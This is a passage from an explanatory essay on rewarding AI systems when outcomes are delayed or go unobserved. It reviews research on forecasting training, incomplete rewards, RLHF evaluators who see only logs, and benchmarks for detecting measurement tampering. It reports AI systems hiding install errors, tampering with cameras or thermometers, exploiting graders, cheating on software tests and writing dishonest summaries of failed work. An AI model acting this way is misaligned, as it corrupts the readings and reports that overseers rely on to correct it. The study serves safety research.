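Ye and colleagues have encouraging evidence, over short periods, that practice on quick questions helps with slow ones. Compared with training on one date per event, training on several improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead. For questions running up to 2028, Chandak and colleagues could only test whether a model's forecasts were consistent with one another. Training improved consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. Earlier research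 had found that consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

### The cost of waiting

If each round of training must wait for the outcomes of the previous one, a one-day delay allows 365 rounds a year, a four-week delay allows 13, and a six-month delay allows two. Asking more questions at once gives each round more data, but does not add rounds.

Developers could instead start a new batch every day and update the system whenever results arrive. With a six-month delay, though, today's results would be for answers the system gave about 180 updates ago. The current version might no longer give those answers, so rewarding them would teach it less.

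Replaying old questions avoids this problem, because the current system answers them anew. But Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of questions loses value as newer models appear that have already read about the outcomes. Reusing the questions does not solve this either. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues showed each question to their model only once, because repeated exposure led to severe overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. To practise ten-year forecasts on past events, developers would need a model that had read nothing written in the last ten years.

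Late results also have more possible causes. A crate of fish may spoil because the store was too warm, the lorry broke down or the shop left it in the sun. If the company sets the reward from complaints alone, it will sometimes punish the reporter for correctly saying that a shipment stayed cold in the store. Averaging over many shipments would reduce some of this noise, but would not correct a steady bias, such as complaints from one careless shop that always blames the store.

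*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of noise in 150 attempts by AI systems to answer 30 Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without, so rewarding the outcome alone would have reinforced a good deal of bad reasoning.

Even when one outcome is used to reward several forecasts, training may not reward the earlier work that helped with them. Ye and colleagues let their model keep notes from one forecast date to the next, and it did slightly worse than a version without notes. They suggest this was because each forecast was rewarded separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that helped later forecasts.

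### The cost of paying early

To avoid these drawbacks, developers can reward something they can measure now that usually correlates with the delayed result. Chai and colleagues rewarded the quality of a forecaster's work, regardless of the outcome. A second language model scored each stage of the research on criteria such as whether the evidence was reliable and whether it justified changing the forecast.

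On 126 Polymarket questions, Chai and colleagues' best model had a Brier score of 0.147, close to the market's 0.134. But most of the improvement came before the early reward was used. The untrained model scored 0.221, a better system for managing its notes lowered this to 0.193, and training on example forecasts lowered it to 0.162. In a simpler set-up without the new note system, the same reward scheme raised accuracy with one training algorithm but lowered it from 69.8% to 65.1% with another. Chai and colleagues could measure these effects only after the outcomes were known.

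The market price is another possible stand-in. The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes a model first trained to predict Polymarket prices, which are less random than real outcomes. The training later switched to real outcomes because the prices had their own limits and biases.

Online companies have much longer experience with early measures. They want to know how a change will affect their users in six months, but most of their experiments last only days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the results after two weeks and after two months supported the same decision 95% of the time.

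The exceptions mostly involved pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from users, and the quality of content. When Facebook removed some quality controls from post ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. YouTube did the opposite and demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's after three months. In both cases the early measure reflected what attracted people at the time more than what kept them coming back, much as the first ratings did in the shopping study.

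Statisticians call an early measure of this kind a surrogate. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two conditions for using one. First, once we know the early measure, also knowing which version of a product someone used must not help us predict the late result. Second, the relationship between the early measure and the late result must be the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

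An early measure can rise while the late result falls, which is called the surrogate paradox. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a change to a streaming service that might greatly increase viewing among subscribers who were going to stay anyway, while slightly reducing it among those likely to leave. Total viewing would go up, but more people would cancel.

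Outcome-based training makes both conditions less likely to hold, because it favours anything that raises the early measure, including methods that never appeared in the old data. People designed the changes that Netflix tested, so the 95% figure may be too high for a system trained directly on an early measure. Developers could guard against this by waiting for the late results of a random sample of cases and comparing them with the early ones. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for testing the stand-in.

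### Consequences that come too late for any training

A late consequence can still affect training if somebody waits for it. The results of a system's last reports will always arrive after its final update, but they can help train its successor. For example, a company could use complaints about December's shipments to set rewards for a reporter it trains in March.

Somebody may eventually be able to check a claim about the distant future, such as a forecast of the sea level in 2150, but no system in use before then can learn from the result. Replay doesn't help, because the event hasn't happened yet. The forecast is still true or false by van Fraassen's standard, and if anyone measures the sea level in 2150, the forecast will also count towards manifest adequacy.

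*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a forecasting platform, addresses questions such as what the global order will be in 2050. It compares these questions to futures contracts, on which traders settle gains and losses daily instead of waiting for delivery. The platform would score forecasts at intervals, using early indicators and the consensus of later forecasters as temporary substitutes for the actual outcome.

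This would provide regular feedback, and later forecasters would know more than earlier ones. But a reporter trained on these scores would be rewarded for predicting what forecasters will believe in, say, 2030. If they are wrong about 2050 in a predictable way, the reporter will score higher by making the same mistake, and the outcome that could correct it will still be 20 years away.

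## What happens to facts in channels nobody reads?

The consequences of a report may come too late to affect the reward. Other facts already exist when the developers set the reward, but no overseer looks at them. A channel is any route by which a fact could reach an overseer, such as a camera, a log, a test or a customer complaint.

A thermometer in the cold store's back room might write the temperature to a file every minute, but no overseer ever opens the file. Or the room might have no thermometer, so there is no record. In both cases the temperature is observable but has no influence on the reward.

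If the temperatures were saved to a file, somebody can open it next year, find out which shipments got warm and use the answers to train a new reporter. If they weren't, the temperature at 3 a.m. last Tuesday is probably lost for good.

### How neglect turns into harm

Many systems trained on outcomes also act. Suppose the company lets an AI system run the cooling. Each day the overseers count the crates in good condition in the front room, but not the back room, and set the reward by that number. Each room holds 100 crates. Cooling a room for x hours a day keeps 20x − x² of its crates in good condition, so each extra hour helps less than the one before.

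A single compressor serves both rooms, for ten hours a day in total. If each room had its own, the reward would give the system no reason to change anything in the back room.

| Hours in front | Hours in back | Good crates in front (the reward) | Good crates in back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 8 | 2 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

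Moving from two hours in front to five is a real improvement. After that, each extra hour spoils more crates in the back than it saves in the front. The last two hours save 4 crates and spoil 36. The reward rises in every row, so overseers who look only at the reward see steady progress.

Economists studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the tested skills instead.

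In the version of the model that matters most here, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort across all the tasks. A little more effort is equally burdensome on any task, so the worker will divide effort between two tasks only if a little more effort earns the same on both. Extra effort on a task that nobody can measure earns nothing. To keep the worker doing both, the employer therefore can't pay extra for the measured task either.

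Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result of this kind for a builder working on someone's home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into those. If there is any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all their effort into finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed wage, the builder is still happy to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the homeowner asks. The best contract in the model is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

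This remedy works poorly in outcome-based training. If every answer earns the same reward, the adjustments to the parameters cancel out on average and the system learns nothing. Developers would be relying on the system's existing habits, as the homeowner relies on the builder's willingness to work.

The conclusion also depends on the tasks competing with each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the measured task when work on one task makes the other easier. If cold air from the front room leaked into the back room, rewarding cooling in the front room could help both.

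### The theorem on incomplete rewards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) brought this line of economics to AI, and urged researchers to treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem and not just as poor engineering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, then proved how bad the results can get. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that people value. Utility, U, is continuous and rises with each of them.
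- Only states s that satisfy a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, are possible. C is also continuous and rises with each attribute, so at the limit people can have more of one thing only by giving up some of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The reward depends on fewer than L attributes, and is continuous and rises with each one it mentions.
- The system keeps changing the world until the reward reaches or approaches its highest possible value.

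Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could earn more reward by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

That outcome need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set (here, one that is closed and bounded). Then, for any level u, however low, optimising the reward will eventually bring utility down to u or below if the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, if compactness fails at some level, there is an incomplete reward that a system can maximise without this guaranteed loss.

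Compactness means, loosely, that if the world is pushed far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to ensure compactness. An unlimited loss requires something that can keep getting worse. The cold store has diminishing returns, but its loss is limited because the back room can't have less than zero hours of cooling.

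Under the theorem, an incomplete reward can still be useful at first. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its reward includes only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventual loss occurs whichever two attributes the reward includes.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on limiting how strongly a system optimises. In the cold store, such a limit would mean stopping at five hours in each room, but the front-room count alone doesn't show when to stop.

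Two changes to the model remove the guaranteed loss. If the system cannot affect the unmentioned attributes, as with separate compressors, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. People can also revise the reward as they go, such as by rewarding the front room until both rooms have five hours and then stopping the system. In that version, however, people must see the whole state of the world, including the back room, before each revision.

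### An evaluator who sees only a log

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reward depends only on what it includes, but a human evaluator usually guesses about what is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what a system learns from RLHF when people base their evaluations on such guesses.

In their model, a sequence of events has a true return, G, the total reward that the evaluator would assign with full information. The system sees everything, but the evaluator sees only observations, such as the lines of a log. The evaluator uses these to form a belief about what happened and estimate the return, G_obs. The evaluator tends to prefer whichever of two logs has the higher estimate. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise the average of G_obs.

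The estimate can be wrong in either direction:

overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to compare a policy, meaning a system's way of behaving, with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average estimated return are both higher than the reference policy's. It looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

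A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true return, meaning that it gives up return to keep the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It compares a truly best policy that RLHF would not choose with a policy that RLHF would choose but is not truly best. The RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

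G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻

The RLHF policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means the overestimation error has risen, the underestimation error has fallen, or both.

### What silence means to the evaluator

In two small examples from Lang and colleagues, an AI system installs two pieces of software and the evaluator reads only the log. Both examples show how much depends on what the evaluator believes about missing output.

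In the first example, installing the second package may fail. The system can skip the package, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. The log records a success with either install method, but it records a failure only with the normal one. An evaluator who finds nothing about the package in the log assigns probability p to the system having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it never having tried.

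Suppose, for example, that the true return is 0 for not trying, −5 for a failure with an error message and −6 for a hidden failure. An evaluator who sees the error estimates the return at −5. An evaluator who sees no message, and assigns probability p to a hidden failure, estimates it at −6p. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever p is below 5/6. If p is higher than that, the system learns to leave the errors visible.

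The system's choice determines whether the overseer has an unread record or no record at all. This differs from putting a false line in the log, which would alter a reading.

An evaluator can be too suspicious. In one simulation, skipping the second package was the best choice, but feedback from a very suspicious evaluator taught the system to attempt it anyway.

In the second example, a normal installation is quiet, meaning it writes to the log only if it fails. The system can install the package quietly, skip it, or install it with a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Quiet installation is best, but it leaves an empty log if it succeeds and an error message if it fails. Skipping the installation always leaves an empty log, so it never looks worse than installing quietly.

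When the simulated evaluator was 90% confident that silence meant success, ordinary RLHF taught the system to skip the package. When the evaluator was 10% confident, the system learned to produce the long log. Quiet installation would not look best at any level of confidence, because the log doesn't contain the information the evaluator needs.

Lang and colleagues also tried a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four simulated cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck. The modified version requires developers to know what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. Even then, the feedback can be ambiguous. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was ready to discard errors, so developers can learn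 only an average value for the two from the evaluator's choices.

These deliberately simple simulations use artificial evaluators, so they show that the mechanism works but not how common it is. Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' study of hurried human evaluators as evidence of similar behaviour in larger systems. The programming half of that study supports this better, because Chandna and colleagues found faults in the question-answering half.

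### What software tests leave unread

Programming is the best-documented current case. Developers can easily reward a coding system for passing tests, but tests cover only some of what a program does. Anyone can read the code, so researchers can go back and see what the tests missed.

On open-source projects, maintainers do this reading and decide whether to merge proposed changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared their decisions with test results. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems with automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

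Maintainers sometimes disagree, so METR also asked them to review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turned a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher on average than their acceptance rates. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

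Some of the rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. Others were for changes that failed to fix the problem or broke other code. These are most like B's errors about shipments that nobody checks, because the program did something wrong that the tests did not cover.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The study measures how much the tests miss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training, so we can't tell from it whether rewarding models for passing tests made the rest of their code worse.

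*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, that includes maintainers' standards in the score. Maintainers wrote criteria for each task, some of them compulsory. In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was identical, so a test of what the program prints would not catch the problem. The change still failed a compulsory criterion, because a later edit to the function could make the first line of the warning inconsistent with the rest.

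Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more compulsory criteria and puts more weight on requirements that the instructions leave unstated. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, a thorough programmer should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. This shows that current models still fall well short of the maintainers' full criteria, but 45.5% is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because a change that fails any compulsory criterion scores zero and the others receive a weighted score.

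While preparing the tasks, Cognition audited the material with an AI agent, which found a security flaw in code that one of the projects had already adopted. The project's reviewers had not noticed the flaw, although it was observable all along.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to a change are often written for that particular solution, so they can be too strict for other solutions. This seems to have had little effect on METR's result. When maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, they found valid changes for only 1 of 27 issues.

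### Pollution on unmonitored days

Researchers can rarely compare behaviour in a read channel with behaviour in an unread one, because the unread channel usually has no readings. Air pollution in the United States is an exception. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed them face costly restrictions. To save money, many monitoring sites measure the particles only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes in advance.

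Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013 to estimate pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. Pollution was about the same on each of those days and 1.6% lower on the monitored day, a difference similar to that between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit.

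The satellite is a rough substitute for a monitor on the ground, because it measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide, at about 10:30 in the morning. But that imprecision would not explain a drop every sixth day, and Zou's comparisons make other explanations unlikely. There was no gap around sites that took measurements every day. After 490 sites closed, the gap around them disappeared. There was also no gap around monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit, which suggests that the gap depended on the penalty rather than the mere presence of a monitor.

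Local governments seem to have helped. When the air is bad, they issue warnings and ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day.

The study shows that a published schedule can lead to good readings that don't represent the days in between, even if nobody tampers with an instrument. The calendar was the kind of cue that reporter B needs. Officials could read the calendar and understood the penalties, but a trained system would have to learn a cue from its rewards. We therefore can't use the 1.6% figure to estimate how often training would produce such behaviour or how large the effect would be.

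The study is also only weak evidence for the kind of harm in the cold store's back room. Zou found that pollution fell on monitored days but found little sign that it rose on unmonitored days to compensate. Officials apparently made an extra effort on monitored days without reducing their effort on the others.

Location can also be a cue. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that local governments in China responded to new automated monitors by concentrating on the areas around them, where pollution fell by a relative 3.2%. Choosing the right day would have helped little because the monitors were automated, but officials still knew where the monitors were.

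## What happens when the system can alter the readings?

Suppose an overseer does open the temperature file from the cold store's back room, compares it with the reporter's claims and sets the reward in good time. The file is still little help if the AI system that runs the cooling can also affect the thermometer, because the check can then give a false result that the system helped to produce.

### The guarded diamond

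Christiano and colleagues built their vault example around the possibility that the system can alter the readings. The vault holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. Its owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so they have an AI system operate it. The system considers many possible sequences of actions. For each one, the predictor forecasts the camera's video, and a model trained on people's judgements scores that forecast. The system then carries out a sequence with a high score.

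Some sequences score well because they keep the robber out. Others might score well because they leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera so it shows a diamond whether or not one is there. The owners can't identify these by studying the actions, because many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The search can't tell them apart either, because it compares only the forecast videos, which look the same.

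The owners could install more cameras, including some pointed at one another. Christiano and colleagues think that using many independent sensors is a sensible precaution, but they don't want to rely on it. A capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor, and it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They would rather get the answer from the predictor, which must represent any interference in some form to forecast the video correctly. A direct translator's answer would be that the diamond was gone, whereas a human simulator's would be that it was safe.

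False readings also affect training differently from unread ones. When nobody reads a channel, truthful and careless reporters earn the same reward for their claims about it. When the readings are false, the truthful reporter earns less. In the cold store example, 12 of the 120 checked shipments were warm, and the system earns the usual reward of +1 for agreeing with the thermometer and −1 for disagreeing.

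| Reporter | Reward if the readings are accurate | Reward if the 12 warm shipments read as cold |
|---|---|---|
| Right about every shipment | 120 | 96 |
| Always answers "stayed cold" | 96 | 120 |

The overseers would also believe they had checked 120 facts when they had checked only 108. The other 12 were about the shipments that got warm, and for those the overseers would have seen only false readings.

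### Phenomena and appearances

Van Fraassen's 1980 definition requires a theory to fit the appearances that measurement reports describe. The vault camera's image is such a report, and it shows a diamond. A reporter that outputs "the diamond is there" matches the image, so it seems to meet this requirement.

Van Fraassen's later distinction between phenomena and appearances explains what has gone wrong. As Hricko recounts, *Scientific Representation* (2008) separates the two, which the earlier book often treated as the same. Phenomena are observable things of any sort, including objects, properties and events. Appearances are the contents of measurement outcomes, or what the phenomena look like in a particular measuring set-up. Van Fraassen compares this to the difference between a person and the person's appearance, and admits in a note that the earlier discussion of Newtonian mechanics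 had blurred the distinction.

The diamond is a phenomenon, and its image on the screen is an appearance. If the diamond is gone but the screen still shows it, anyone who walked into the vault would see an empty pedestal. A report that the diamond is there fits the appearance but is not empirically adequate, because it is wrong about something observable.

The blurring did less harm in the Newtonian example, because nobody can directly observe the absolute motion that underlies a planet's apparent motion. The picture of the vault is meant to show an ordinary object, which people can observe directly.

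A careful reader could reach the same verdict from the 1980 book alone, because its standard covers appearances that nobody observes as well as the pictures the owners have.

The false image on the screen still matters because people can see it too. An adequate account has to reflect both that the pedestal is empty and that the screen shows a diamond. It can do this if it includes the interference with the camera, but not if it simply trusts the camera.

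### A benchmark for detecting false readings

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into a task that researchers could score. The paper defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements of an outcome to make it look good when it isn't. Each example in its four datasets contains a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements of some fact about it, and the true answer, which the researchers withhold from the detector.

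The examples are divided into a trusted set and an untrusted set. In the trusted set, the situations are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and every measurement is correct. The untrusted set covers a wider and harder range of situations, and its measurements are sometimes wrong. Developers might face this division if they first trained a system to imitate people, whose actions they understand, and then used reinforcement learning to raise its reward. The system's actions might then become harder to follow.

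| Dataset | Fact in question | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Is the diamond still in the vault after a short program has run? | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond | 25,000 |
| Stories | Will the AI system in a story meet its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transaction records | 3,825 |
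| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether an edited version of the text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | 5,313 |
| Programs | Is a program correct? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 |

The text dataset is the most contrived. Each condition on the list triggers certain edits to any text that meets it. The last condition triggers three edits, but other conditions can trigger similar ones, so all three may appear in a text that doesn't meet the last condition.

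In the diamond dataset, a "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code that may change what is in the vault. For example, if the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard stone, the hardness measurement will still be positive. Of the 25,000 examples, 5,000 are trusted. The 20,000 untrusted examples include 8,000 real positives, in which the diamond is there and every measurement is positive, and 2,000 fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. In another 7,000, every measurement is negative, and in the remaining 3,000, the measurements disagree.

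Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They then used each detection method to turn this predictor into a detector meant to separate real positives from fake ones. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Most of the methods use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

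- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, as when one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty pedestal. The hope is that the probe will also recognise successful attempts.
- Dirtiness probing trains the probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake ones will look strangest.
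- Probing after concept erasure removes the information that "every measurement is positive" from the internal activity, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. Ideally the probe has to use the truth, because the easy substitute has gone.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the whole model further but leaves some untrusted examples out of the training of its overall forecast. The aim is to make that forecast depend on the fact itself and not on signs of tampering.

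For comparison, there were two simpler approaches: training the model on the trusted examples alone, and training it on the measurements from both sets.

On the diamonds, all four methods beat the simpler approaches. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing 0.91 in one analysis, and exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 in another. Exclusion fine-tuning did just as well with part of it removed, so the reasoning behind the method probably doesn't explain its success. Roger and colleagues write in one passage that no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in a summary table they list four that did.

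A detector also needs a cut-off score. For the two best methods on the diamonds, the researchers could estimate one without the true answers. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Performance was similar on kinds of action that the researchers had left out of training.

The other datasets were harder. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and some simpler approaches did worse than guessing. On the text properties, this method beat the simpler approaches but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On the programs, no method beat the simpler approaches by a significant margin. The underlying predictor also scored only 0.77 to 0.80 at forecasting the programs' test results, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for the diamond measurements, so its internal activity may have contained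 little for a probe to find.

The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, stopped working on another version of the stories, in which each text stated openly whether the auditor would find such evidence. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe learned to detect whether the overseer would notice anything wrong, rather than whether anything was wrong. Some variants that trained the entire model instead of a probe still scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

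The benchmark doesn't test what happens when training rewards a system for getting past the detector, because Roger and colleagues wrote the false readings into fixed datasets. They also acknowledge that asking a capable language model would solve some of the datasets. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "true" answers. Asking a model might not work when it knows things that people do not, because it could answer as a human simulator.

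### Later results

The best published scores on two of the datasets have since risen. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the probe for evidence of tampering and obtained 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they give for 2023. They used the same method and suspect that the gain came from chance differences in training the underlying predictor, so they caution against a direct comparison.

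Their own method, ACE, addresses a weakness of that probe. The probe learns from examples in which the measurements disagree, but a system whose tampering never failed would produce no such examples. ACE doesn't need measurements from the untrusted set. It trains two classifiers that must both be right about every trusted example, where the diamond is there exactly when every measurement is positive. On the untrusted examples, it trains them to disagree more confidently where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking the diamond and the other the measurements. Because the dataset contains tampering only where the diamond is missing, the classifier that answers "no" when the two disagree should be the one tracking the diamond.

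ACE came within about 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories it did much better than the simpler approaches but worse than the probe. It depends on a guess about how often the two classifiers should disagree, and the classifiers may learn an irrelevant difference. Daniels and colleagues didn't test it on the text properties or the programs, where the 2023 methods had performed worst.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for unusual internal activity without using several measurements of one fact. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained detectors to flag cases where the model's internal activity differed from its activity on the training examples. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may help when little is at stake, but need to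 improve before anyone relies on them when more is at stake.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a more general doubt about this research. Researchers usually test such methods on models they have trained to hide something but have not built to resist the methods. A high score therefore gives only limited assurance about a system whose training rewarded it for escaping detection.

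Detection looks easier when the detector can read what the system did. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests six language models as detectors of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. The best three had an AUROC of 0.96. Four of the six were almost perfect at recognising tampering with the reward, but did worst on a small group of cases that exploited the environment. The weakest detector, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of the innocent cases at the standard cut-off. These scores don't apply to the vault, where people can see the system's actions but can't work out their effects.

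### How often trained systems interfere with their tests

The benchmark's false readings were artificial, but current AI systems do interfere with tests of their own performance. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released as its flagship in July, on a set of software tasks. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests that it was not supposed to see.

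The cheating made the test results hard to use. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task the model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating attempts. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

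A system can interfere with a measurement without breaking the instrument. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes two kinds of reward hack that no earlier model had shown, both in tests of AI research. In one, the model improved a speed measurement without making the whole program faster. In the other, it trained a forecasting model on the data that the grader would use to judge the forecasts. The clock and the grader both worked correctly, but their readings no longer showed what the researchers wanted to know.

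Fewer sources report rates measured during training. Digital Applied (2026) summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the document that describes the models' testing. In coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and the summary puts the actively exploitative share at 6%. Because Anthropic measured these rates in high-risk environments, they probably overstate how often such conduct occurred in training as a whole.

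A system can also produce a false reading by misreporting its own work. Users may treat a coding system's summary of its work as the record of what happened. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic asked its models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. Developers can evidently reduce such false reports a great deal, though the newest model in that group did slightly worse than the one before it.

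The rates are much lower in broader monitoring. According to a 2026 document on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found conduct that included disabling checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) it monitored.

The 6% is a share of training episodes in environments that invite exploitation, while the 0.01% is a share of all monitored responses, most of which probably offered nothing to exploit. The difference therefore doesn't show a 600-fold improvement between models. Both figures also include only what the monitoring caught. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

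### Rewarded interference and planned interference

A system may interfere with a reading because training rewarded it for doing so, or because it predicts that doing so will improve the reading. Either cause can produce the same false reading, but the two call for different remedies.

A system can learn to interfere with a thermometer without knowing what a thermometer is for. Suppose the cold store's cooling system earns +1 when the thermometer shows less than 5°C and −1 when it doesn't. Early in training, coordinating its fans and compressor to cool the whole room works on 30% of attempts, while directing cold air at the thermometer works on 90%. The average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for cooling the room and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for cooling the thermometer. Training will therefore make the system cool the thermometer more often and the room less often, which also gives it less practice at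 cooling the room.

The vault system could plan to interfere with the camera without ever having done so or been rewarded for it, because it scores plans by their forecast videos before carrying any out. The Alignment Research Center, in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, notes that predictive models may form part of a planning algorithm or of a policy learned in training. In either case, developers may end up with a system that corrupts their measurements if that is easier than achieving the real goal.

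Changing the instrument is one way to distinguish a system that plans its interference from one that has learned a fixed action. If the company moved the thermometer to another wall, a system that had only learned to blow cold air at the old spot would get a worse reading, while one that planned could work out where to direct the air. The test is not conclusive, because training can also reward a general habit of looking for the easiest way to get a good reading. A system with that habit would also adapt to the new position, and would then in effect be planning.

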